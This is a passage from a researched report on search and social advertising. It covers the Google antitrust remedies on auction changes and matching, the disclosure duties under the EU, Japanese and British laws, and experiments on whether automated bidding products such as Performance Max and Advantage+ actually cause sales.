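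The argument fits format pricing reasonably well, because the advertiser gets a larger ad and more clicks for its money, but it fits squashing badly, because in the example A pays 50% more for the same clicks from the same people. Google could reply that B's 0.10 was only an estimate, which may well be too low because Google has little data on a new advertiser, and that narrowing the gap gives newcomers a fairer chance. Uncertainty about new advertisers is a real problem in auction design, but a correction for it should raise some prices and lower others, whereas Mehta found a pattern of adjustments that raised them.

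Advertisers could also have stopped buying ads. Nobody paid more than their maximum bid, and Google's revenue from advertisers kept growing, so most evidently still found the ads worth the price. That price could still have been above the competitive level, because a monopolist can take a large share of a customer's gain and still leave the customer with a reason to buy. Mehta concluded that Google had raised prices without fear of losing advertisers and had earned monopoly profits by doing so.

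Google's secrecy weakens the defence further, because if higher prices reflected better ads, Google would have had good reason to tell advertisers so. Google had a legitimate reason not to describe its scoring in full, since that would help advertisers manipulate it, but it could have announced that a change would raise typical prices by 5% without explaining how.

### Searches that vanished from the reports

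Years before Performance Max had a search terms report, advertisers with ordinary search campaigns had one, which the court calls the search query report. It showed them what people had typed before clicking on their ads.

Until 2020 the report listed every search that had led to a click. Google then began to leave out rare searches, without telling advertisers how common a search had to be to appear. JPMorgan Chase found that the share of its keywords it could not see rose from about 5% to 20%.

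Google gave privacy as its reason, which Mehta called the "ostensible" ground. The concern has some basis. People sometimes type their own name, address or illness into a search box, and a search made by only one person can identify that person. An advertiser who knows when someone arrived on its website could link the search to that visitor. But a published threshold would have protected people just as well and told advertisers how much of their spending they could no longer check.

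A threshold applied to each search separately can also hide patterns that reveal nothing about any one person. Suppose 120 people click on the mattress shop's ad after searching for mattress disposal, and each types it differently, adding a street, a size or a day of the week. At $1 a click, the shop pays $120 to reach people who want to get rid of a mattress. Because each search occurred only once, the report might show none of them, and the shop wouldn't learn to block the word "disposal". Google could have reported that the word appeared in searches leading to 120 clicks without revealing any complete search.

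Mehta thought the change was small, but it mattered to him that Google could make it at all. He wrote that the change showed "a monopolist unconcerned about product changes" that reduced advertisers' control over the auctions they entered. A seller with strong competitors would have had to consider the risk of losing customers like JPMorgan.

### Keywords that match more than they name

By the time the report shrank, advertisers had already lost some control over which searches their keywords could match. Before 2014 they could choose to buy only searches that matched a keyword exactly or with minor grammatical differences. That year Google required all advertisers to accept close variants. Since 2018 an "exact match" keyword has also covered searches that Google judges to have the same meaning.

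Broader matching is useful because people phrase the same request in many ways, and a small shop can't list them all in advance. Google has long said that about 15% of the searches it sees each day are new to it. The advertisers who objected in court wanted broader matching to be optional.

The change also raised prices by bringing more bidders into each auction, which Google called "thickening" the auctions. Suppose two shops with equal click rates bid $2.00 and $1.20 on the search "memory foam mattress". The winner pays $1.20. A third shop has bought only the keyword "spring mattresses", but Google decides that is close enough and enters its $1.70 bid. The winner now pays $1.70, or 42% more.

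The third shop pays nothing in that auction, so its owner has no reason to notice that the shop took part. If it had bid $2.50, it would have won a search it had not chosen to target and paid $2.00. In both cases Google earns more than the $1.20 it would have received when advertisers could opt out.

Extra bidders raise the price noticeably only if they value the click nearly as much as the other bidders do. A shop that sells camping air beds would bid little on a memory foam search if it bid accurately, so the price would hardly change. But in 2014 many advertisers still set one bid for each keyword, so their bids did not fall when the match was worse.

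### What advertisers asked for and got

In the remedies phase, the Justice Department and the states asked Mehta for four measures to help advertisers. He granted one of them in September 2025.

| Request | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed data on every search text ad shown or clicked | Refused | No good evidence that it would increase competition, and much broader than the harm |
| A true exact-match option, also for negative keywords | Refused | Google had dropped it more than ten years earlier, and there was little evidence of current need |
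| Real-time export of all campaign data from Google's tools | Refused | The case had never been about access to such data |
| Disclosure of changes to the text ad auction | Granted in narrower form | Google had hidden price increases behind such changes |

The request for detailed data went well beyond restoring the old report. For each ad over the previous 18 months, including ads that nobody clicked, Google would have had to supply the search, the keyword it matched, the price, the position on the page, the score, any conversions and "any other metric necessary" to judge the ad's performance. Omkar Muralidharan, a Google vice president, testified that this would cause an "explosion" of information. Google already provided all but one of the named measures, but only as totals for each search rather than for each ad.

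Mehta found the wish to undo the 2020 change understandable and accepted that advertisers would benefit from more data. He refused to order the reversal because an antitrust remedy has to restore competition, and the enforcers had hardly tried to show that this one would. Their economist offered no opinion on it. They relied on Paul Vallez, an executive at Skai, which makes software for managing search ads. Vallez said that more detailed data could help advertisers shift money between search engines but was "not necessarily geared just for that".

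Mehta also pointed to his earlier finding that advertisers divide their search budgets roughly in line with each engine's market share. He took this to mean that better reports would not shift much spending, and wrote that the "competitive juice is not worth the squeeze." Advertisers might divide their budgets that way because they lack the data to do better, but nobody gave him evidence of this.

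The open-ended wording also hurt the request. Vallez agreed that an advertiser might use it to ask for a searcher's location, email information or age. Mehta thought the wording was likely to cause disputes that the court would have to settle. He might have ordered a narrower version that only brought back the hidden searches, but the enforcers hadn't proposed one.

Mehta rejected the request to restore true exact match. He said the remedy fitted the harm perfectly, but Google had removed the option in 2014 and the enforcers had called nobody from the advertising business to testify that advertisers still needed it. Their only witness on the point was Kinshuk Jerath, an academic expert in digital marketing, who testified that true exact match "still has a role to play". Mehta called this "a thin reed". He gave more weight to Muralidharan, who said automated bidding had largely removed the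 need for exact match.

Jerath answered that keywords decide which searches an ad can appear on, while automated bidding decides how much to offer for them. The difference often matters little to the mattress shop, because if the system matches its ad to a search for mattress disposal and predicts hardly any orders, it bids only a few cents. The difference matters more when the prediction is wrong, or when an advertiser has reasons to avoid a search that a conversion rate doesn't capture. A hospital, for example, may not want to advertise on searches about malpractice even if some of those searchers book an appointment.

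Automated bidding also doesn't keep other advertisers out. If the spring mattress shop's software predicts that 3% of memory foam searchers will buy, it will bid for them, and the memory foam shop will pay more. This may make the auction more efficient, since both shops have something to sell to that searcher. But because the memory foam shop still pays more, Muralidharan's argument applies much better to the waste from loose matching than to the higher prices.

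The request for real-time exports would have covered all the data in Google Analytics and several other Google products. Mehta wrote that it "wildly misses the mark", because the enforcers had never alleged that withholding this data was unlawful or an effect of the monopoly.

### The duty to disclose auction changes

Mehta did order Google to be more open about the auction itself. Advertisers had called it a "black box", and Jerath testified that they base their bidding strategies on what they know of its rules and adjust when the rules change. An advertiser who learned that a change would raise prices by 5% could lower its targets, test another search engine or at least know that its own ads hadn't caused the increase.

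The enforcers had asked for a monthly report on every change. Google objected that this would be a heavy burden and might reveal trade secrets. Muralidharan estimated that the requirement could mean thousands of disclosures a year, though Dischler had testified that only a fraction of Google's ad experiments become permanent changes. Mehta told the enforcers to work out narrower criteria with a technical committee, a group of experts that helps them supervise Google. He suggested that Google report full launches, or changes that it expects to raise prices for the typical advertiser by more than some percentage.

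The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on 5 December, turned this into a procedure:

1. The enforcers propose to the court which types of change Google must report and how often, after hearing the committee's views.
2. Google sends the committee and the enforcers a periodic report that lists those changes.
3. For each change, Google includes its public announcement or explains why it doesn't need to make one.
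4. The enforcers can challenge any disclosure they consider inadequate.

Google doesn't have to report experiments, but it must disclose any change to the auction that results from one.

A second opinion issued the same day, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), prints each side's proposed wording beside the final text. Google's version omitted the right to challenge a disclosure and made the committee a joint author of the proposal instead of an adviser. Mehta adopted the enforcers' version almost word for word, explaining that once the government has proved an antitrust violation, courts resolve remaining doubts about the remedy in the government's favour. This principle helped the enforcers with the wording of a remedy he had already accepted, but it wasn't enough to justify remedies he thought lacked evidence.

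The reports go to the committee and the enforcers, not to advertisers. The mattress shop will learn of a change only if Google announces it, voluntarily or under pressure from the enforcers. This is still a large improvement on a system in which only Google knew, because experts who see every reported change in order can notice a pattern that no single advertiser could.

Much depends on the threshold, which the judgment doesn't specify. If Google had to report only changes that raise prices by more than 5%, it could make five increases of 3% without reporting any of them, and Mehta found that Google had raised prices in small steps before. Applying the threshold to the total increase over a year would close that gap. A threshold based on the typical advertiser could miss a change like squashing, which might raise prices by 50% for a few advertisers with very popular ads and leave the median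 advertiser's price unchanged.

The exemption for experiments is reasonable, because Google runs many and drops most of them. But an advertiser whose clicks cost 10% more for a month because of a test that Google then abandons will never hear about it.

The duty also covers only the auction for search text ads. The bidding software is a separate system, even though Google runs both. When Google changed how its software bids for campaigns with limited budgets in August 2026, prices for those campaigns rose, but the rules for ranking and charging ads may not have changed. Google announced the bidding change, though the wording of the judgment probably did not require it to.

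### Rival search engines in the partner network

The judgment also affects where advertisers' money can go. To help competitors get started, Google must let approved rival search engines show its search text ads on their own pages, on terms no worse than other partners get. It must also include these rivals in its search partner network, the group of outside sites involved in the 2023 controversy over ads on porn and pirate sites.

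The enforcers wanted advertisers to be able to choose each rival's site individually, even if they had opted out of the rest of the network, to the extent that Google already offered that choice for other partners. Mehta left this provision out of the final judgment. The judgment therefore does not guarantee that an advertiser who wants to support or test a new search engine can buy ads there without also buying the rest of the network.

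The judgment gives advertisers some protection from fake traffic. Google doesn't have to supply ads for searches generated by software or made by users outside the United States. Rivals also have to submit audits of how often they use the separate service that gives them Google's search results. Google may keep using its ordinary rules on how partners display ads.

### The appeals in late 2026

Both sides appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the enforcers asked the federal appeals court in Washington in July 2026 to uphold the finding that Google monopolised search but to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others. The states warned that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct",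 according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" and that this principle settles the case (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to prioritize the case so that it could hear oral argument as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

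The main dispute is over Google's payments for default placement, which affect advertisers indirectly. A stronger rival search engine would give them an alternative when prices rise, and would probably restrain Google more than a disclosure rule. Google's appeal could also remove the one measure advertisers won, the duty to report auction changes. That duty rests on the finding that Google broke the law, so it would end if the appeals court overturned the finding.

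The details of the remedies are also in dispute in the trial court. Mehta set no date for the enforcers to propose the reporting rules, giving them "a reasonable period of time" after the committee's appointment. Google has told him that the Justice Department and the states are trying to impose unreasonable measures that go beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. It is unclear from Law360's summary whether those measures include the reports on auction changes.

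### AI Max

Google kept loosening the link between keywords and searches while the case went on. In May 2025 it introduced AI Max, a set of features for ordinary search campaigns. With AI Max on, Google uses an advertiser's keywords, ads and web pages to find other searches it considers relevant, including ones that no keyword covers. It can also rewrite the ad to suit the search and choose the page the visitor lands on. Advertisers who had avoided Performance Max to keep control of their search campaigns were now offered some of the same automation within those campaigns.

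In September 2026 Google began automatically moving campaigns that used certain older search features to AI Max. One of these features, Dynamic Search Ads, already let Google choose searches based on the advertiser's website, so the move changes less for its users than it would for advertisers who buy only exact-match keywords. But those users had agreed to a particular feature, and Google replaced it with a broader one.

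Advertisers can still limit AI Max by switching off the wider matching for a group of ads or by blocking searches with negative keywords. A keyword that is identical to the search also takes priority over AI Max's own matches. These controls work well for an advertiser who knows what to block. The mattress shop that lost $120 to people looking for mattress disposal would first have to find out that those searches were triggering its ads. As Google matches the shop's ads to a wider range of unusual searches, more of its clicks are likely to come from searches too rare to appear in the report.

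## Laws that require platforms to report to advertisers

Under the US judgment, Google reports auction changes to enforcers and a committee of experts. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lets advertisers request information themselves. The largest platforms must tell an advertiser what each ad cost and supply data for checking that it ran. Google, Meta and Amazon have had to comply since March 2024.

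### Prices and proof of delivery

Under Article 5(9), an advertiser can ask for daily information on each ad it placed, free of charge. The platform has to disclose the price and fees the advertiser paid, what the publisher (the owner of the site or app) received, and the metrics used to calculate these amounts.

Suppose the mattress shop sells in Germany and runs two ads in a recipe app through Meta's Audience Network. It pays €5.00 per thousand impressions for each. The app's owner receives €4.00 for one ad and €2.00 for the other, so Meta keeps 20% of the first price and 60% of the second. If the owner refuses to share these figures, Meta gives the shop only the owner's average for the day, which is €3.00 if both ads ran equally often. The shop would then wrongly conclude that Meta keeps 40% of each price.

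The European Commission, which enforces the law, notes that platforms give app owners only a yes-or-no choice about sharing prices. An owner who wants to share prices with one advertiser has to share them with every advertiser.

Under Article 5(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, advertisers learn most about ads on other companies' sites and apps, because ads on search pages and social feeds involve no separate payment to a publisher.

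Article 6(8) covers delivery and performance. Platforms must give advertisers free access to their measuring tools and to the data needed for "independent verification", including "non-aggregated" data that the advertiser can load into its own tools. Totals aren't enough, because they can match by accident. Suppose Google charges the shop for 1,000 clicks, and the shop's website records 1,000 visits to the advertised page. The totals would agree even if 120 of the clicks never led to a visit and 120 visitors came from somewhere else. With a list of individual clicks, the shop could find the missing 120 and ask Google about them, though some would be people who closed the page before it loaded.

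### Who has to answer and who can ask

These duties apply only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company's advertising service counts only if the company also runs another service on the law's list, such as a search engine or a social network, so the law doesn't cover companies that sell only ad technology, whatever their size.

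The Commission has designated the advertising services of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta. It decided not to designate those of Apple, TikTok and Microsoft, partly because those services are small in the EU. Google's designation covers its DSP as well as Google Ads, so European advertisers can demand from Google the kind of records that many companies in the ANA study struggled to get. They can't use the law to demand such records from The Trade Desk.

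The advertiser has this right even when an agency runs its campaigns, and it can authorise the agency or an auditor to collect the data. Publicis's clients, by contrast, learned about their Trade Desk fees from a memo. The law covers services to businesses established in the EU or to users there, so it doesn't cover an American shop that advertises only in the United States.

### What Google and Meta provide

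Google's *EU DMA Compliance Report* (2025) describes new files that list prices and fees for each event, and free data on individual clicks in Google Ads. Google also added detailed YouTube data to its DSP. In June 2024, it opened a form for requesting data that isn't already available, under a neighbouring article of the DMA. Google decides whether a request falls within that article, but the law forbids it to stop a dissatisfied advertiser from complaining to a regulator or a court.

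Meta (2026) relies mostly on tools it already had. Its campaign dashboard, Ads Manager, offers more than 350 data points that advertisers can export. The main addition for advertisers is a report on what app owners received for Audience Network ads shown to people in the European Economic Area. None of the changes Meta highlights for the past year concerns advertisers' reports. Amazon, the other company with these duties, describes a more detailed fee report and a pricing guide in its *2026 compliance report annex 2* (2026).

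The law doesn't define "non-aggregated", and Google and Meta interpret it differently. Meta uses the word for figures on an individual ad. If the shop's pillow ad ran 100,000 times, the shop gets totals for that ad, which it can split by time, place or age group, but not a separate record of each impression. Google's click data is closer to what an auditor needs, but it leaves out most impressions because most never lead to a click.

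An advertiser who exports Meta's totals can check Meta's arithmetic, but not whether the ads appeared. Meta also cites its accreditation by the Media Rating Council, but the accreditations it lists cover Facebook and Instagram, not the Audience Network, which received much of the money overspent in April 2023.

### Whether the duties reach inside automated campaigns

Neither article exempts fully automated campaigns, so the shop can ask what it paid for an ad that Performance Max bought. But Meta doesn't mention Advantage+ in its account of how it complies, and Google doesn't mention Performance Max in the summary of its advertising measures. Google's new YouTube data doesn't help either, because it is for users of the DSP, and advertisers buy Performance Max through Google Ads.

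Google's report describes the situation in March 2025, before Performance Max had a channel report. This suggests Google didn't think the law required a breakdown by channel.

The wording of Article 5(9) also fits these campaigns badly. It covers "each advertisement placed by the advertiser", which is clear enough if the shop writes an ad and decides where to run it, but the law doesn't specify whether each combination that Performance Max assembles is a separate ad. If a platform can treat them all as one, the price "for each ad" may be little more than the campaign's average.

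Under the duty to disclose metrics, platforms in practice explain such things as whether they charge per click, per impression or per conversion, according to the Commission. This wouldn't tell the shop why a click cost €2.25 instead of €1.50. An advertiser on Google Search could argue that its predicted click rate must also be disclosed, as a metric on which its price is calculated, but neither Google's summary nor Meta's report applies the duty that broadly.

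### Complaints and enforcement

In April 2026 the European Commission called the new reports "a clear step beyond the pre-DMA baseline", but some small firms and other business users had told it that the data was too coarse to judge a campaign or compare platforms. They also complained about inflated metrics, limited access to raw logs, and platforms that used privacy as a reason to withhold detail. The Commission doesn't say how many businesses made each complaint, and unhappy customers are more likely to respond to a consultation, so the complaints are better evidence of what problems exist than of how common they are.

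The Commission concluded that it was too early to decide whether to amend the articles, but it left open the possibility of guidance or stronger enforcement. Some EU governments had suggested going further by requiring platforms to make their advertising tools work with those of other companies. Depending on its terms, such a requirement could help independent bidding software compete with Google's own.

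Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act has so far concentrated on other parts of the law. The European Commission's *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (2026) lists two decisions with fines, neither about reports to advertisers. In July 2026 the Commission fined Alphabet €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million over its app store rules, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* (2026).

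The Commission has gone further for advertisers under ordinary competition law. Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google's ad tech monopoly* reports the Commission's finding that Google Ads preferentially sent advertisers' bids through Google's own exchange, even when this wasn't in their interests. Daily price records might not have exposed this, because the shop could see from them that it paid €5.00 through Google's exchange, but not that another exchange would have sold it the same space for €4.00.

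### Yearly reviews in Japan and case-by-case rules in Britain

Japan's government questions the platforms on advertisers' behalf. Its law on the transparency of digital platforms first covered large shopping sites and app stores. The Jakarta Post's *Japan to regulate digital ads under law on tech giants* (2021) reported a plan to extend it to advertising.

Each platform sends a yearly report to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). As METI (2025) explains, the ministry hears from business users, consumers and academics, and then publishes an evaluation and a summary of the report. It can recommend changes and publicise its recommendations. If a platform fails to disclose what the law requires, METI can also order it to do so, with penalties for disobeying. It cannot order a platform to meet its separate duty to set up fair internal procedures.

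According to METI, the December 2025 evaluation covered ads on Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, Yahoo! Japan and LINE, and ads that Google places on other companies' sites. The 2026 review, which began in June, also includes TikTok, according to MLex's *Japan starts annual review of Big Tech's fair dealings with business users* (2026). Japan therefore reviews TikTok's advertising service every year, but the European law does not require the service to report to advertisers.

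METI concluded in 2025 that Japan's digital-transparency law had improved conditions for Japanese businesses, but that platforms still had to improve how they use customer data and stop favouring their own services (MLex, 2025). A draft evaluation two months earlier had raised concerns about the weak bargaining power of small firms (MLex, *Japan's METI panel weighs draft evaluation of tech companies under platform-to-business law*, 2025). Some critics call the law "toothless", which a ministry official disputed (MLex, *Japan's digital-transparency law to remain key for fair platform practices*).

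A small shop may still benefit more from the Japanese system than the European one. It probably has nobody who can analyse a file of individual clicks, but it can report a problem to the ministry and leave the ministry to question Google. The shop won't learn from the ministry's review whether its own campaign wasted money.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search and search advertising in October 2025. The status lets the authority write rules for Google one at a time, including rules on the information Google gives customers, the notice it gives of changes and the way it presents default settings. Advertisers gain a right to information only when the authority writes a rule that provides one.

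### Privacy, trade secrets and fraud

Privacy is the strongest objection to disclosure because it is also a legal limit. The European law requires platforms to follow data protection rules when they share data, and a file of individual clicks with times and locations could identify people. Platforms have responded with secure systems in which an auditor can run queries on detailed records. In a typical version, the auditor might ask how many of an advertiser's impressions lasted less than a second, and the system returns only the total. This protects viewers well but is weaker as an independent check, because the auditor has to trust that the platform has loaded every record.

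The dispute over Article 6(11), which requires Google to share search data with rival search engines, shows that privacy rules can remove most of the useful data. The European Commission said Alphabet's first proposal would have removed between 90% and 100% of unique searches. Advertisers had a similar problem when Google dropped rare searches from their reports. In July 2026 the Commission set detailed terms for anonymising and sharing the data. It could do the same for Article 6(8), because the law lets it specify how a company must comply with any duty in Article 6. It has no equivalent general power over Article 5(9).

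Trade secrets are a weaker objection to these two articles. The law requires publishers' consent before their prices are disclosed, and it doesn't require platforms to publish their bidding models or scoring formulas. In the US case, Google cited trade secrets to oppose a monthly report on every auction change, a much broader disclosure than a record of one advertiser's purchases.

A list of the clicks that a platform refused to charge for would help fraudsters test disguises for their bots. The Media Rating Council sees the same risk in blocking bots immediately. Reporting only totals slows this testing but doesn't prevent it, since a fraudster can test one disguise a day on its own ads, and Google already tells advertisers how many clicks it removed as invalid. This risk is a good reason to delay the results of fraud checks or give the details only to an auditor, but not to hide prices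 or the names of sites, which reveal little about how the platform detects bots.

### A record, an explanation and a way to refuse

If the shop's automated campaign spent €300 on ads in a children's puzzle game, the shop might want a record of the spending, an explanation of why the system chose the game, and a setting to prevent this from happening again. The laws differ in which of these they require.

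| Law | Record of what was bought | Explanation of why | Setting to refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(9) | Price and fees for each ad, daily on request | Only the metrics behind the price | None |
| EU, Article 6(8) | Data for checking delivery and performance | None | None |
| Japan's platform law | No record of an advertiser's own campaign | General terms of business | None, though METI can recommend changes |
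| British rules for Google | Only if the authority writes a rule | Only if the authority writes a rule | Only if the authority writes a rule |

Article 5(2) of the European law lets people on Facebook and Instagram refuse to have their data combined for personalised ads. Advertisers have no equivalent right to refuse a placement, so they can exclude only what each platform allows. Google has added exclusion settings since 2023, while Meta has removed some.

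An explanation is harder to require by law, because an automated bidder's reason for buying a click may be little more than a predicted chance of an order. But the shop could use even that number. If the average prediction for 1,000 clicks was 2%, the shop should expect about 20 orders. If it gets only ten, the predictions were probably too high, because accurate predictions would be followed by ten or fewer orders only about 1% of the time. The shop would need only the average for the clicks it bought, so a law could require platforms to report it without exposing Google's model or any individual searcher.

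## Experiments on whether automated spending causes sales

An automated bidder can correctly predict 20 orders from 1,000 clicks and still add almost nothing to a shop's sales, if nearly all of those customers would have bought anyway. The platform's reports don't show this because they use a fixed rule, called attribution, to decide which sales to credit to ads. A common rule on Meta credits an ad with any purchase within seven days of a click or one day of a view. Marketers call a sale incremental if it would not have happened without the ad. Nobody can observe what a customer who saw the ad would have done without it, so the shop can only estimate incremental sales by withholding the ad from some people, chosen at random, and comparing what the two groups buy.

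### Why a bidder pursues people who were already buying

The target-bid formula multiplies the target by p, the chance that a click leads to an order. The shop would want the formula to use p − q instead, where q is the chance that the same person would have ordered without the ad.

Someone who types a mattress shop's name into Google has probably decided to visit it. Suppose 30% of the people who search this way and click the shop's ad order, and 29% would have clicked the free result and ordered anyway. Suppose also that 2% of the people who search just "mattress" and click the ad order, and 0.5% would have found the shop and ordered without the ad.

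| | Searched for the shop's name | Searched for "mattress" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an order with the ad | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of an order without it | 29% | 0.5% |
| Bid at a $50 target | $15.00 | $1.00 |
| Bid if only caused orders counted | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Price paid per click | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| Cost per credited order | $3.33 | $30 |
| Cost per caused order | $100 | $40 |

The system bids 15 times as much for a person who searches for the shop's name as for one who doesn't, although the ad does more to raise the second person's chance of buying. Few rivals bid on the shop's name, so those clicks stay cheap. On the dashboard, orders from name searches cost a ninth as much as other orders. When only the orders that the ads caused are counted, those from name searches cost two and a half times as much as the others.

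Cheap credited orders also let the system overpay for others. Suppose it spends $100 on 100 clicks from searches for the shop's name, which bring 30 credited orders. It can then spend $1,300 on 1,000 ordinary clicks, which bring another 20. Those 20 orders cost $65 each, which the $50 target would otherwise rule out, but the dashboard shows 50 orders at an average of $28. The ads caused 16 of the 50, at $87.50 each.

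Automated bidding systems target past customers and people with full baskets because both groups are already likely to buy. The orders are real and no one has to cheat, so the checks that catch fake leads would not detect a problem.

TikTok bought ads to attract new users to its own app. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of new users that TikTok's tracking system credited to those ads with the number that randomised experiments showed the ads had brought in. In the eight published comparisons, from two markets, the credited number was 2.8 to 4.3 times the measured one, so 64% to 77% of the credited users would have joined anyway. Li and colleagues work for TikTok, but TikTok was the buyer here, so they had no obvious reason to make its spending look wasteful.

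Platforms can also credit their ads with too few sales. *The Meta Report* (2025), by Haus, a company that runs sales experiments for advertisers, compared Meta's reports with Haus' own tests. It found that counting only purchases made within seven days of a click understated the purchases Meta's ads had caused on the brands' own sites by 15% on average. People sometimes see an ad, don't click it, and buy later, so a count based only on clicks leaves out their purchases.

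### eBay switches off its search ads

In 2012 eBay was sending search engines an automatically updated list of more than 100 million keywords. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes what happened when the company stopped buying some of them.

eBay first tested ads on searches that included its own name. In March 2012 it stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engines but kept them running on Google for comparison. Free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks. eBay had mostly been paying for visits from people who were already going to its site and clicked the first link they saw.

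eBay also tested whether ads worked for searches that named a product but not eBay. For 60 days it stopped buying all such keywords on Google in regions with about 30% of its US traffic, and compared sales there with sales in the rest of the country. The estimated return was −63%, meaning eBay got back about 37 cents for each dollar it spent on the ads. The 95% confidence interval, the range of returns reasonably consistent with the data, ran from −124% to −3%.

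A conventional analysis of eBay's sales and ad spending, without an experiment, gave an estimated return above 1,600%. People search for products when they want to buy something, so ad clicks and sales rise together even if the ads have no effect. An analyst with years of the company's data could have controlled for season and region and still been wrong by a wide margin.

New and infrequent customers bought more because of the ads. Frequent customers bought the same amount either way, but their clicks accounted for most of the cost. Suppose $80 of every $100 went to ads for frequent customers and caused no sales, while the other $20 brought in $37 from new and infrequent customers. The $20 would have been a good investment, but the average return on the full $100 would still be −63%. A bidder that counts credited sales would tend to spend even more on frequent customers, because they are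 the most likely to buy.

eBay's results may not apply to a small mattress shop. In 2012, nearly everyone in the United States had heard of eBay, and its site ranked at the top of the free search results for its own name. A small shop may rank lower or have a rival's ad above its link. eBay's experiments also measured only short-term sales. Uber later cut $100 million in advertising with similar results, but it had no comparison group.

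### What Google and Meta measured

The best figure in favour of automated bidding comes from the search antitrust case. Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling cited an estimate in Google records that auction-time bidding, which sets a bid for each auction, improved advertisers' return by 15% to 30% over software that resets bids periodically during the day. Google produced the estimate, but not as marketing material. It came up because a group of states accused Google of keeping the feature from advertisers who used its tool to buy Microsoft's search ads.

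A gain of that size is plausible, because a system that can tell "leather boots" from "boot repairs" should waste less money than one that can't. But the figure covers only more precise bidding, not the effect of also handing over the audience, placement and ad, as advertisers do in Performance Max.

Meta's figures are about a fully automated product. When it launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022, Meta reported that they had a 12% lower cost per purchase than advertisers' usual campaigns, based on its analysis of 15 A/B tests. These are tests in which the platform randomly divides users between two campaigns. Meta later cited a 22% higher return on ad spend among US advertisers after they adopted the campaigns, from a study it ran in 2024. Advertisers choose when to adopt a new product and often change their ads at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence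 than the 15 tests. (The 22% improvement that Meta cited when it removed targeting exclusions is a separate figure.)

The 12% figure is limited because Meta's A/B tests compare attributed results and don't establish which campaign causes more sales, as Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. Meta also offers advertisers a Lift test, which compares people who can see a campaign with a random group who can't, and counts all purchases in both groups, whether or not Meta credits them to an ad.

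The 12% advantage is real if both campaigns are credited at the same rate with purchases they didn't cause. Suppose the ads caused 80% of the purchases credited to the usual campaign. Advantage+ would then have to cause more than 70.4% of its credited purchases (0.88 × 80) to keep any advantage, so a share ten percentage points lower than the usual campaign's would eliminate it.

### What outsiders have tested

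No academic team appears to have published a randomised test of Performance Max or Advantage+ against manual campaigns, but economists have run very large experiments on Meta's advertising in general. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 70,000 Facebook and Instagram advertisers and found a median cost of $38.16 for each customer gained because of the ads. The cost was higher when Meta could not use data from other companies' sites and apps to choose who saw the ads. This is evidence that the modelling inside these products helps advertisers, but not that they should give up manual control.

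Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, ran a similar experiment with more than 200,000 US businesses and found that returns varied widely. Automation could therefore have good average returns even if many advertisers lose money on it. In a smaller experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, gave Facebook users a browser extension that, for some of them, replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Clicks fell sharply, so targeting finds interested people, though it may also find people who were going to buy anyway.

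The direct comparisons of automated and manual campaigns come from measurement vendors, mainly Haus. Its customers had run 640 experiments on Meta ads since the start of 2024, including some that compared Advantage+ with manual campaigns. Haus mostly turns ads off in some regions and compares total sales there with sales elsewhere, so its results don't depend on which sales Meta attributes to its ads.

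| Measure | Advantage+ compared with manual campaigns |
|---|---|
| Return in Meta's own reports | 2.4% higher |
| Caused return halfway through the test | 9% higher |
| Caused return including the days after the test | 12% lower |
| Brands that got the better caused return | 42% (manual: 58%) |
| Share of the effect that came from new customers | 70% (manual: 65%) |

Advantage+ did better than manual campaigns in Meta's reports and worse in the experiments, as the argument about credited sales predicts. For every $100 of revenue that Meta reported, manual campaigns caused about $12 more revenue than Advantage+ did. Advantage+ also spent 18% less per day, which should have helped its average return, since the first dollars in a campaign usually buy the easiest sales.

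The change between the middle and the end of the test matters for a shop like the mattress seller's. Both kinds of campaign kept causing sales after the ads stopped, but the later sales raised the return on manual campaigns by 32% and on Advantage+ by only 17%. Advantage+ seems to find people who are close to buying and get their orders quickly. It would have come out ahead in a test that stopped after nine days. Haus's tests ran for about 19 days on average, plus nine days of tracking late purchases, which may still be too short to capture mattress sales.

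Olivia Kory, Haus's chief strategy officer, wondered whether Meta's system might be "too good" at finding likely buyers, according to AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)*. The new-customer figures rule out the possibility that the system just shows ads to a shop's past customers, but it could still be finding newcomers who were about to place their first order anyway.

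The results are less conclusive than headlines suggested. Haus published no uncertainty intervals and did not say how many of the 640 tests compared the two kinds of campaign. If both kinds performed equally well, a 58 to 42 split would be unusual in about 150 tests or more but quite ordinary in 50. Haus sells experiments, and its customers spend an average of $14 million a year on Meta. Kory told AdExchanger that Meta had since updated the system that selects ads, and that Advantage+ might have improved a lot.

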